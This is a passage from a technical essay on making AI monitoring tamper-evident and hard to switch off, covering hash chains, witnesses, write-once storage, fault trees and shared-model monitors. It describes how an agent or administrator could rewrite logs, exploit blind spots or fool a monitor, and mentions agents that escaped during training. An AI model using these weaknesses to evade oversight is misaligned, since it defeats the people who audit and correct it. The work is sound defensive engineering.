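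Whether to stop an activity when monitoring stops depends on how much harm a stop would cause, how much harm unrecorded activity could cause, and whether the activity can stop safely at all. A train can usually stop safely, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Most AI research can wait until the next day.

The stop should also come at a sensible time. Halting a train between stations because its data logger had failed would make little sense, but the railway could refuse to let the train start its next day of service until someone had fixed the logger. Under that rule, the train at Waterfall could not have run with loggers that nobody had switched on.

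A fail-open system should still raise an alarm, keep what records it can and make the gap visible to someone outside. The company should decide in advance which uses may fail open, and keep those uses narrow. If a hospital relies on the company's model to watch over patients in intensive care, that service could have its own account, restricted to that use. A chief executive who claims their access is too important to interrupt has a much weaker case, because they can almost always wait or do the work without the model.

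## Records that cannot be rewritten unnoticed

A fail-closed gateway ensures that the log store has saved a record before the user gets an answer, but it does not protect that record afterwards. An administrator could delete the chief executive's conversations a week later, and the gateway would keep running because it had already received confirmation that they were saved.

Cryptography cannot stop someone who controls a disk from changing what is on it, but it can make the log tamper-evident.

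### Hash chains

A hash function turns an input of any length, whether a log entry or a book, into a short output of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash.

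The company could store a hash next to each log entry, but an administrator who changed an entry would simply replace its hash too. A hash chain makes this harder by linking each entry to all the earlier ones:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, hᵢ is the hash stored with entry i, and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, traces this kind of linking to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to timestamp documents.

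A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry, squares the result and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the log records that in one hour an engineer sent 12 requests, the chief executive sent 45 and an agent sent 30. The starting hash is zero, so the first entry's hash is 12² = 144. For the second entry, 7 × 144 + 45 = 1,053, whose square is 1,108,809, so the hash is 809. The same steps give 249 for the third.

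An administrator then changes the chief executive's 45 to 5.

| Entry | Hashes in the original log | Hashes that fit the changed log |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer: 12 | 144 | 144 |
| Chief executive: 45, changed to 5 | 809 | 169 |
| Agent: 30 | 249 | 369 |

Anyone who recomputes the chain now gets 169 where the log holds 809. If the administrator changes that hash to 169, the third hash is wrong, because it should now be 369. To hide a change to one entry, the administrator has to replace its hash and every hash after it.

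An administrator who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute the chain from there onwards, because the hash function is public and needs no password. The new chain will show no sign of the change. Recomputing it is also quick. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that hash-chained recording was 93 times slower than adding entries to a plain list, but still handled about 44,600 entries a second on one processor core. At that speed, hashing the company's 10,000 daily requests takes about a quarter of a second, and rewriting a chain of a million entries takes less than half a minute.

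*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls and logs what agents may do, has the same weakness. The hash chain in its log reveals individual edits and deletions, but it reveals a complete rewrite of the log only if someone has kept the latest hash elsewhere.

The end of a chain is also vulnerable. If someone deletes the last 50 entries, the remaining ones still form a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A chain alone revealed them at every position except the last entry. In this design, each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so no later entry contains the hash of the last one.

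A chain by itself therefore helps detect accidental damage, or tampering by an agent that briefly gains access to part of a log. To expose an administrator's rewrite, the check must depend on a secret the administrator does not have or a hash the administrator cannot change.

### Keys that the log destroys

A message authentication code is a tag computed from an entry, much like a hash, but computing it also requires a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce the right tag for a changed entry. However, the server needs the key to tag new entries, so anyone who takes over the server gets the key and can forge tags for old entries too.

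Cryptographers addressed this in the late 1990s by having the server keep changing its key. In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called the aim forward integrity, meaning that a break-in today should not let anyone alter yesterday's records unnoticed. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a logging design of this kind in 1998.

In a simple version, the server starts with a key K₀, and an auditor keeps a copy elsewhere. After tagging each entry with the current key, the server hashes that key to get the next one, Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ), and erases the old one. Recovering an earlier key from a later one is hard. The auditor can compute every key from K₀ and check every tag.

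If the overnight agent gains administrator access just after the server tags entry 5,000, it finds only the key for entry 5,001. It can write whatever it likes from then on, but the auditor will notice any change to the first 5,000 entries, which may record how it broke in.

This works only if the server tags those entries before the agent takes control. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that many systems queue events and process them later, so a fast attacker can alter the queue first. Their system, Nitro, tags events immediately inside the kernel, using eBPF (described earlier), and changes its key after every entry. It also encrypts the stored tags so that an attacker cannot delete the newest entries and restore an old tag to hide the deletion.

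Tamper-evident systems can also lose records when a machine is busy, and a tag cannot protect a record that the system dropped before tagging it. Nitro reduces this loss. In seven stress tests on 36-core machines, an earlier system called QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most about 2%. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro also performed 10 to 25 times better in the stress tests, and 2 to 10 times better in more ordinary workloads such as web browsing. They tested general Linux logging rather than AI agents, but hundreds of agents working at once could put a similar load on a server.

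Changing the key does not protect against someone who has K₀. The administrator who set up the server may have copied it, and if the auditor is an employee, the chief executive can demand it. The method therefore protects much better against an agent or an outside attacker than against the people who run the log. It is also less convenient to check. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that it needs careful key management and that the auditor has to verify entries in sequence.

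### Checkpoints held by witnesses

With a witness, the company does not have to keep a secret from its own administrators. At fixed times, it signs the latest hash and sends it to the witness, an outside party that keeps it as a checkpoint. In the toy example, the witness would hold 249. If the administrator rewrote the log, its last hash would be 369, which would not match the checkpoint.

The checkpoint is 32 bytes plus a signature and reveals essentially nothing about the conversations. An audit firm, regulator or university could therefore act as a witness without reading private data.

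An administrator can still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint. At 10,000 requests a day, hourly checkpoints leave up to about 417 entries exposed, while a checkpoint every minute leaves about seven. The witness should raise an alarm when a checkpoint is late, as it would for a missing heartbeat. Otherwise, an operator can delay a checkpoint to edit the log and blame a network fault. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own system.

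It is awkward to check an individual record against a single hash at the end of a chain. Suppose an investigator wants to confirm that one of the chief executive's conversations from January is genuine, and the witness has only a checkpoint from December. The investigator would need all the entries in between to recompute the chain.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log of four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the company computes H(a, b) and H(c, d), then hashes those two results together to get the root, which it sends to the witness. To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the company gives the investigator the entry, d and H(a, b). The investigator hashes the entry to get c, hashes c with d, and hashes H(a, b) with the result. This final hash matches the witness's root only if the entry is unchanged.

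The proof for a log of four entries needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The investigator doesn't have to see any other conversation.

Similar proofs can show that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. The witness can request such a proof with each new checkpoint to confirm that the company has only added entries. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach published a design in 2009 that needed only 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events, according to *Right to History* (2026).

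Certificate Transparency uses these methods to keep public logs of billions of certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Browsers can refuse a certificate that isn't in a log, so website owners have a strong reason to get theirs recorded. A company's AI logs are private, and someone who wants to hide a conversation has a reason to keep it out of them. Certificate Transparency is therefore good evidence that the mathematics works at scale, but weaker evidence that anyone would check a company's internal logs.

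### Why witnesses must compare what they were shown

A dishonest company could keep two logs, one with the chief executive's conversations and one without them. It would send checkpoints of the full log to the regulator and of the shortened log to the audit firm. Each log grows normally, so neither witness sees anything wrong.

Witnesses can discover the deception by comparing checkpoints. If two witnesses hold different roots for a log of the same length, at least one root belongs to a false version. The company signed both, so it can't easily claim that a witness invented one.

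Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ways to detect forked logs, which share a beginning and then split into different versions. Checking one log at a time revealed none of the ten forks, whether the log used a chain or a Merkle tree, while comparing roots with previously published ones revealed all ten. The second result is unsurprising, since different entries give different roots, but it shows why several witnesses are not enough unless they compare roots with each other.

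The system publishes roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Everyone sees the same roots, so witnesses do not have to compare them among themselves. Publishing a root after every 100 events would cost about $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum network, but about $2.30 on a network built on top of it. These figures combine measured computing needs with assumed prices, so actual costs will vary.

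A public ledger seems unnecessary for most companies, since two or three witnesses that exchange checkpoints every day would do the same job. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider blockchains worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. With either approach, someone has to check the roots. Standards for this are still immature. IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a draft for agent logs, has the platform rather than the agent sign the records, but leaves the roles of witnesses to a future revision.

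### Write-once storage

A checkpoint can show that someone deleted a record, but it cannot restore the record. To recover it, the company needs another copy that is hard to delete.

Write-once storage lets users add records but not change or delete them until a set date. Amazon S3, a widely used cloud storage service, offers this through its Object Lock feature. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends Object Lock in compliance mode for agent logs that a company needs for compliance.

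Object Lock has two modes. In governance mode, only users with a special permission can shorten the lock or delete a record early. This protects against mistakes and ordinary staff, but an administrator may have that permission or be able to grant it. In compliance mode, nobody in the customer's account can shorten the lock or delete a record before the lock expires, including the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account.

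The protection in compliance mode lasts only as long as the account does. If the company closes the account, Amazon permanently deletes its contents after a 90-day period in which the owner can still reopen it. Companies often keep logs in a separate account so that other administrators can't reach them, and closing that account may not disrupt anything else, whereas closing one that also runs the company's products would cause an outage that everyone would notice. It is safer for an outside organisation to own the account that holds the second copy, or at least to receive a warning when someone closes it, so that it can object within the 90 days.

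How long records stay locked also matters. AWS suggests keeping compliance logs for one to seven years and operational logs for 30 to 90 days. Someone could make a record disappear without tampering with the store by having it classed as operational, so that it expires sooner. The company should therefore log changes to how records are classed, and staff who don't run the store should review those changes.

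### Recent designs for AI agents

Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and published roots. For each action, it records what the agent proposed to do, which rules the system checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. In tests on a single computer, it took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. At 10,000 requests a day, the log grows by about 5 MB a day. Preparing a root for publication took around 30 milliseconds, once every 100 events.

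The workload was mostly simulated, with 38 events from real coding agents as a check. Even if the actual delay were ten times longer, it would be small compared with the seconds or minutes a model can take to answer, so delay is a poor reason to keep an editable log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave the model's reasoning out of the record, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid logging it. This makes the record less useful for the kind of analysis OpenAI relied on after the Hugging Face incident, because that analysis needed the models' reasoning. A company that monitors its own models should probably include the reasoning.

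*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent logs with a SHA-256 hash chain. For high-risk systems, it requires one record before and another after any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message. If the second is missing, investigators at least know where to look. If a crash interrupts the log, the agent must record the gap when it resumes.

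Sharif's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF's status page lists it as an individual submission, and the IETF has not adopted or endorsed it. The August 2026 revision will expire in February 2027 unless a new revision replaces it.

At the draft's lower trust levels, agents may write their own records. At higher levels, a separate component such as a gateway "should" write them, which in internet standards is a strong recommendation rather than a requirement. A company could therefore follow the format and still let the monitored party write the log, although the first record of each session is supposed to disclose this.

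### What a perfect log can leave out

Like the separate log machine, these methods cannot show that the system logged every event or that each entry was true when it was written.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and records what it does. They added a hash chain to the harness's log, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

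Omissions also happen without any sabotage. In 19 of 28 runs with another harness, SWE-agent, the saved record lacked actions that the model had requested, though the remaining entries looked complete. The harness had rejected some of the model's replies, for instance because they contained several actions at once, and had recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the changes. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the untouched ones. When three people judged each record and the majority decided, they flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones.

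Comparing each record with a separate ledger worked much better. The researchers kept this ledger themselves, outside the harness, and recorded in it what passed between the harness and the model. In one set of tests, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The researchers had fixed the comparison rules before these records existed, so they could not have adjusted the rules to fit them.

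Yue Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that the second record is necessary. Suppose a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends, and the agent's log shows two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log, its signatures and any checkpoints are identical in both cases. An auditor who sees only these cannot tell which case is true, and so can never properly conclude that the claim holds.

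A claim that the agent sent no unapproved email is easier to disprove than to support. One email delivered by the mail server disproves it if a complete list of approvals doesn't cover that email. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that would have shown any unapproved email, and has to compare it with the agent's log in both directions. An email that appears only on the mail server suggests that the agent's log is incomplete, while one that appears only in the log suggests that the agent invented it or that the mail server didn't record it.

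The proof assumes that the second record is accurate and outside the control of the party under audit. In the hypothetical AI company, the gateway's log meets that condition when the party under audit is an agent, but not when it is a gateway administrator or the chief executive. Checking the chief executive's use requires a record from someone else, such as a cloud provider's bill. Dai and colleagues found that the copies kept by the provider of one model matched their ledger exactly, so a firm that rents its model can ask the provider for a second record. A company that runs its own model on its own machines has no such provider, which makes its leadership harder to check.

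Special hardware can prove that the gateway is running the expected software (attestation), but it would not detect a request that bypassed the gateway.

### Erasure

A log that nobody can delete may conflict with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. Conversations with an AI model can include medical questions, names and details about people who never used it. The right has exceptions, including for data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim, but these will not cover every record.

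One answer is to encrypt the content of each entry and build the chain from hashes that can stay the same when the content is erased. To erase an entry, the company destroys that entry's key. The content becomes unreadable, including in backups and write-once storage, but the chain still verifies. *aiAuthZ* combines this idea with deletion. After a set period, it clears the encrypted content but keeps a record of what the agent asked to do and what the system decided. It also adds an entry to the chain to record the erasure.

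The company has to destroy the right key. Agent Flight Recorder derives a separate key for each event from a key for the whole batch, so an investigator given the keys to three events out of a thousand cannot read the rest. But destroying an event's key achieves nothing if the company can derive it again from the batch key, so the company would also have to destroy the batch key, after re-encrypting any events it wants to keep.

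The leftover hash can also reveal what an entry contained. If the entry was only a phone number, someone could hash every possible number until one matched. To prevent this, the company can add a long random value to the content before hashing it, and destroy that value together with the key.

European regulators have been cautious about treating key destruction as erasure. In 2018, the French data protection authority, CNIL, addressed the question for blockchains, where deletion is normally impossible. It concluded that making data practically inaccessible, for example by destroying a key, comes close to the effect of erasure, but it did not declare the two equivalent. In draft guidelines from 2025, the European Data Protection Board stressed that encrypted personal data is still personal data and that today's encryption may not remain secure. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise do not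 claim that their method satisfies the GDPR. They say this depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps records, and whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person.

A company should therefore not rely on key destruction alone. It can keep the encrypted content in ordinary storage that allows deletion and put only the hashes in permanent storage. But the content then loses the protection of write-once storage. A reasonable compromise is to lock the content for a fixed period long enough for an investigation, and delete both the content and the key when that period ends.

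Recording less personal data would also help. AWS recommends removing it before storing the log, because once personal data is in the stored log, every use of the log raises privacy concerns. But a filter that removes names may also remove evidence needed for monitoring, and no later check can recover it.

An administrator with something to hide could also delete any record and label the deletion a privacy request. In Sharif's format, the company replaces an erased record with a marker, called a tombstone, that contains the original record's hash, and checkers accept the resulting break in the chain. But the next entry's hash covers the original record, not the tombstone, so the chain does not protect the reason or date given for the deletion. It is better to add the erasure to the log as a new entry, as *aiAuthZ* does, because later checkpoints then cover it.

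Even then, the entry proves only that someone gave a reason, not that it was true. The company's privacy officer should check that a real person made the request and that no investigation needs the record. When the request comes from the chief executive, someone over whom the chief executive has no authority should decide.

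## Finding the single points of failure

If a company's heartbeats, witnesses and separate log store all depend on the same password, one person who has it can still switch off the monitoring. Such dependencies are easy to overlook when different teams added the safeguards over several years.

Fault tree analysis is a standard way to find single points of failure. The analyst starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to whatever could cause it. Engineers at Bell Labs introduced the method around 1960 to study a ballistic missile, according to *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga). *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) later set it out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

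### Drawing the tree

The event at the top of this tree is "monitoring is off and nobody knows". In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a guide for NASA, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) advise analysts to define success first and then treat anything less as failure. For the hypothetical AI company, monitoring works if it records every request and a person acts on a serious warning within 30 minutes. If the definition covered only recording, the tree would omit cases where people fail to act on a warning.

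The analyst then moves down in small steps. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that if no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either a blocked tap or a lack of water reaching it. The analyst considers the water company much later. Likewise, if nobody stops a dangerous job, either the responder received a warning and did not act, or no warning arrived. An analyst who jumps straight to "the collector crashed" will miss the first possibility.

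Gates connect each event to its causes. An OR gate means any one cause is enough to produce the event, while an AND gate means all of them must occur.

Suppose the company starts with a small system. Two collectors on the gateway each copy every request, so either one is enough. Both send their copies to one log store, where a program looks for misuse and sends warnings to one alert inbox. One administrator account controls the whole system, and nobody outside checks whether it works. To keep the example short, assume every failure is silent.

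Monitoring is off if the log store is off, the inbox is off, or both collectors are off. That is an OR gate with three inputs, the third of which is an AND gate. Each component can be off because it broke or because someone switched it off using the administrator account.

A cut set is a set of failures that together cause the event at the top. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. A broken log store and a broken collector form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the log store is enough by itself. The system has four minimal cut sets:

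- both collectors break
- the log store breaks
- the alert inbox breaks
- someone misuses the administrator account

Every minimal cut set with only one member is a single point of failure, so this system has three. The second collector protects against a crash but not against the administrator, who can switch off both. Ruijters and Stoelinga give a similar example of a computer that can run on either of two processors, both of which need the same power supply.

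Now suppose the company adds an outside checker, which keeps sending test requests and raises an alarm if it gets no response. Monitoring can then stop unnoticed only if the checker fails too. The table shows how many separate failures each cut set now requires.

| What goes wrong | No checker | Checker under the same account | Checker under a separate account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both collectors break | 2 | 3 | 3 |
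| The log store breaks | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The alert inbox breaks | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Someone misuses the administrator account | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If each failure is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, monitoring is silently off about 3% of the time without a checker. A checker running under a separate account reduces this to about 0.03%, but one running under the same account reduces it only to about 1%, because misuse of that account causes nearly all the remaining failures.

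These percentages are reasonable for crashes but not for sabotage. A chief executive who wants to silence the monitoring will probably choose the easiest cut set rather than one at random. The list of cut sets is therefore more useful than the total probability. People may also dislike the total. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA calculated the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back safely. The result was so low that the agency avoided such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

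The tree should go deep enough to show what the components share, such as accounts, power and suppliers, but going much further wastes effort. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that a single valve can have over a hundred parts, and listing them all would make it harder to see that the valve matters.

Removing a single point of failure often means changing the boundaries between systems. SecurityWeek reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed its research network so that a compromised workload can't by itself open a path to the internet or to internal networks.

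### Where to look first

**Top-level credentials.** A cloud account usually has an owner login that can override most other permissions. Anyone who can reset its password, perhaps through a forgotten email address, has the same power. The company should keep this login out of daily use, protect it with threshold approval, and have every use alert someone outside the security team.

**Signing keys** prove that a login, a log or a software release is genuine. In 2023, Chinese hackers stole one from Microsoft and used it to read the email of companies and government bodies, as Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* recounts. They took more than 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Federal officials discovered the theft in their own logs, a type Microsoft then provided only to customers who paid extra. The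 stolen key gave the hackers access to mailboxes but did not disable the monitoring. A company can keep its keys in hardware that signs without revealing them, and use different keys for logins, logs and updates. Witnesses limit the damage from a stolen log key, because they already hold the earlier checkpoints.

The update channel is a single point of failure because whoever can send out new software can replace both collectors within minutes. Someone outside the monitoring team should approve each release, and the two collectors should receive it on different days.

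The **identity service** checks who is logging in. An attacker who controls it can pose as any administrator, and if it fails, responders may be unable to log in and intervene. OpenAI's older post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes research logins that relied on Microsoft's Entra ID, which also helped detect suspicious logins. OpenAI had its own detection tools as well, so Entra ID was not the only defence. It is safer to give the log store separate logins and to keep an emergency account that works without the identity service and sets off an alarm whenever someone uses it.

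**The cloud provider.** If the gateway, the log store and the alerts all run on one provider's machines, a fault there can disable all three. A complete second copy elsewhere may cost too much, but the outside checker and an hourly count of requests are small enough to run easily on another provider's machines.

One edit to the alert list can remove the only person who would object. Alerts should go to at least two people with different managers, and the system should automatically notify anyone who is removed from the list.

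The team that responds to warnings can be a single point of failure, because its members may all be asleep, at the same meeting, or under pressure from the same manager. A second team needs to receive the same warnings and have its own power to stop a job. If neither team responds in time, the job should stop automatically.

### Failures with a shared cause

A fault tree can make a system look safer than it is if the analyst treats failures as independent when they aren't. If two monitors are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%).

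Suppose instead that a tenth of each monitor's failures are common-cause failures, which stop both monitors at once, such as a faulty update. Shared causes then take both monitors down 0.1% of the time, and separate failures overlap by coincidence another 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, of the time. The total is about 0.11%, which is 11 times the figure for independent failures. Over a year, both monitors would be down together for about nine and a half hours instead of 53 minutes.

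A third monitor barely helps if the same causes stop it too, since the time all the monitors are down together falls only from 0.108% to just over 0.1%. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a fiftieth would help far more, because two monitors would be down together only about 0.03% of the time. A company with two similar monitors should therefore usually spend its money on making them less alike rather than on buying a third.

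A separate route for warnings can survive a failure that stops the main one. On 24 January 2026, a task that supplied Microsoft 365 data to WatchGuard's monitoring service stopped running correctly, and the problem lasted more than two days. According to WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026), the alerts built into Microsoft 365 still worked, so customers lost only some of their protection.

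### Microsoft's lost security logs

Microsoft had a larger common-cause failure in September 2024, when a fault in its own collection software lost security logs that customers relied on to detect break-ins. The fault began on the evening of 2 September and Microsoft detected it on 5 September, but it took another two weeks to introduce a workaround, which was only partly effective, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Some services had gaps in their logs until 3 October.

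The cause was a routine fix for a limit in Microsoft's logging service, which triggered a bug in the collectors that sent data to the service. The part of the collector that uploaded records gradually froze, while the rest kept saving new records on the local machine. When the local storage filled up, the collector overwrote the oldest records. Restarting a collector made it upload the records it still held, but the overwritten records were permanently lost.

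A simple heartbeat might well have missed this failure, because most of the collector was still running. The customers' services also stayed up, according to Stewart's *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products*, so users had no outage to complain about. An alarm on the age of the oldest record still waiting for upload would have been a better check. Gradual updates would have helped only if they were slow enough. Microsoft took about three days to detect the problem, so a company that updates its second collector one day after the first could lose both to a similar bug.

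The bug affected at least eight services, including Entra's sign-in records and Microsoft Sentinel's security alerts. It also led Microsoft to undercharge for its Trusted Signing service, because some signing records were missing. If a provider calculates a bill from the same log that a company is trying to check, missing records will also lower the bill, so comparing the two won't reveal the gap. A useful comparison needs a count from a separate source, such as the company's own gateway.

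Microsoft said it had told all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and heard nothing. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024) advises customers to look for gaps in their own records rather than take a provider's silence as reassurance. The advice is sound, though Mitiga sells log storage and so benefits from it. Nobody has linked the loss to an attack, but the same gap would have been very useful to an attacker who knew about it.

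### AI monitors that share a model

Common-cause failure is a particular concern when one AI model watches another. A company may build its monitor on the same model as the agent, because it is the company's most capable model and staff already know how to run it. But if text on a website convinces the agent that it has permission to copy a file, the same text could convince the monitor. If training has given the model a tendency to hide something, the monitor may have the same tendency.

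If a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, adding a second with the same miss rate and independent errors would reduce the misses to 1%. If both use the same model and half of their misses are shared, together they would still miss 5.25% (5% for shared reasons and 0.25% by coincidence). A weaker second monitor that misses 20% would help more if its errors were independent, because the two would together miss only 2%. Full independence is unlikely, though, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

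The company can measure this overlap by running both monitors on 200 records of known misbehaviour. If each monitor misses 20 records and their errors are independent, both should miss about two of the same records. If both miss the same 12, their errors are clearly not independent. The test will still understate the problem if the model can hide kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to include.

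A system with several layers of monitoring can still depend on one layer to catch a problem. At OpenAI, internal coding work and training runs for the most advanced models skip the first layer of detectors and go straight to a reviewer model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. An AI investigator then looks at what the reviewer flags. If the reviewer misses something in this work, the investigator may never see it, so the reviewer looks like a single point of failure for detection. However, the reviewer checks the agent at the end of every turn, which gives it repeated chances to catch a problem. OpenAI also relies on isolation and other safeguards so that a missed warning does not necessarily lead to harm.

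A fixed rule makes a good second monitor because it doesn't rely on a model that an agent could mislead. For example, it could raise an alarm whenever an agent tries to change a monitoring setting, whatever reason the agent gives. However, it would catch only what its author foresaw.

### Testing whether anyone responds

Much of this analysis depends on guesses about how people and machines will behave. Unlike the test requests described earlier, an end-to-end drill also checks that a person acts. At random times, the checker starts a harmless job, such as an agent trying to open a file of fake passwords, and measures how long a person takes to stop it.

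The drill should end only when the job has stopped. Diario TI reports that in the September 2026 case, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job by hand. A drill that ended when someone opened the alert would have counted this as a success.

Replaying an old incident is a narrower test because it can show when an alert would have come, but not whether a tired employee would have stopped the job at 3 a.m. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face records, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

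The more often the company tests its monitoring, the sooner it is likely to discover a silent outage. If tests run at random times, averaging r a day, the chance that none falls within a 24-hour outage is e⁻ʳ, where e is about 2.718. With an average of one test a day, the company has a 37% chance of missing the outage. Two tests a day reduce this to 14%, three to 5% and five to 0.7%.

A test at 9 a.m. every day would catch every outage that lasted 24 hours, but an administrator who knew the schedule could switch off the monitoring at 9:05 and restore it at 8:55 the next morning. If the tests were randomly timed, the administrator could not use the time of the last test to predict the next one.

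Frequent drills can also teach people to ignore warnings. If a team runs three drills a day and gets one real warning a week, about 95% of the warnings it sees are drills. Most tests should therefore stop at the alert inbox, where a program can confirm that the warning arrived, and only a few need to involve people.

If drills to test whether people respond come once a week on average, a problem with the response has an 87% chance of going unnoticed for a day, but less than a 2% chance of going unnoticed for four weeks. Drills at this rate can reveal a team that never answers at weekends, but they will usually miss the one night when the person on call has a flat phone battery. To cover such nights, unanswered warnings should go to a second person automatically after a few minutes.

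Responders should not know which warnings are drills until they have stopped the job. Otherwise, someone with something to hide could claim that a real warning was only a test. Drills should cover leaders' accounts too, because a team that quickly stops an unknown engineer's job may hesitate when the job appears to belong to the chief executive.

### One checkpoint or many monitors

A central checkpoint that every request must pass through, such as OpenAI's Control Room, leaves fewer gaps than many separate monitors, but a single failure there can affect everything.

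Suppose a company has 20 routes to its models, each with its own monitor, and each monitor is down 1% of the time. On average, 1% of activity goes unrecorded, the same as with one central checkpoint that is down 1% of the time. But at least one of the 20 monitors is down about 18% of the time, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18. An agent or employee who can find the broken monitor and choose that route can therefore act unrecorded about 18 times as often as with the checkpoint. The separate monitors do better against accidents, because one failure leaves only a twentieth of the routes unrecorded.

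Shared monitoring software can also bring down the systems it watches. Webtekno's Turkish-language report *OpenAI Tarihindeki En Büyük Kesintinin Nedenini Açıkladı* describes how ChatGPT went down in December 2024 after a new service that collected data about OpenAI's servers overloaded the software that managed them. OpenAI noticed the problem a few minutes before it affected customers, but the overloaded servers kept its engineers from fixing it quickly. The company promised to introduce new software more gradually and to make sure engineers could always reach those servers.

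An outage like this is expensive, but everyone notices it, so a fail-closed checkpoint that goes down does not cause the event at the top of the tree. A checkpoint that still approves every request but has stopped recording some of them is more dangerous. One changed rule could cause this on all 20 routes at once without disrupting the company's work.

A second team would detect this if it independently counted requests on the machines that run the models. OpenAI also says it continuously searches for models running without the checkpoint or with the connection switched off, according to Diario TI. These checks add protection only if the checkpoint's administrators cannot change them. If one account controls the checkpoint, the count and the search, that account is still a single point of failure.

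## Dividing the authority to switch monitoring off

A company can split the powers of a single all-powerful administrator account among several people so that nobody can switch monitoring off alone.

### Four jobs for different people

Accountants call this separation of duties. The clerk who approves a payment doesn't also send the money, so stealing it takes two people. In a monitoring system, different people should run the system, change its settings and read its results, and none of them should be people whose actions it records.

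Combining any two of these jobs creates a weakness. If the administrators who run the log store can also change what it collects, one of them can exclude an account without asking anyone. If they also read the alerts, nobody else will see the warning that the change sets off. If the people who read the results can change the settings, they can search for things the company never meant them to look for.

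Administrators and reviewers use the model too, so the people who run the monitoring can't be completely separate from the people it covers. A workable rule is that nobody runs, configures or reads the monitoring of their own use. At the hypothetical AI company, an internal audit team could review the security team's accounts, and an outside firm could review the chief executive's. A start-up with ten employees doesn't have enough people for this, so it would need outsiders to read the results and have a say over the settings.

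Two controls in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, address this division of authority. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify which duties it must separate and to set access permissions that support the separation. NIST's guidance adds that the people who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. AU-9 requires the organisation to protect its audit records and logging tools against unauthorised access, changes and deletion. An optional addition, AU-9(5), requires two authorised people to approve moving or deleting audit records, a rule known as dual authorisation.

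The two-person rule in AU-9(5) protects only existing records, so it doesn't stop one person from switching off collection. A company should therefore also require two people to approve changes to the logging settings. It can do this under NIST's more general AC-3(2), which applies the rule to any command the company chooses.

### Threshold approval

Dual authorisation is a simple form of threshold approval, in which an action needs the consent of at least k of n named people. Suppose the company names five people, and at least three must consent before any part of the monitoring can be switched off. Each independently has a 10% chance of being bribed, threatened or deceived into consenting.

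With a single holder, the safeguard would fail 10% of the time. With the 3-of-5 rule, it fails if three, four or five holders give in:

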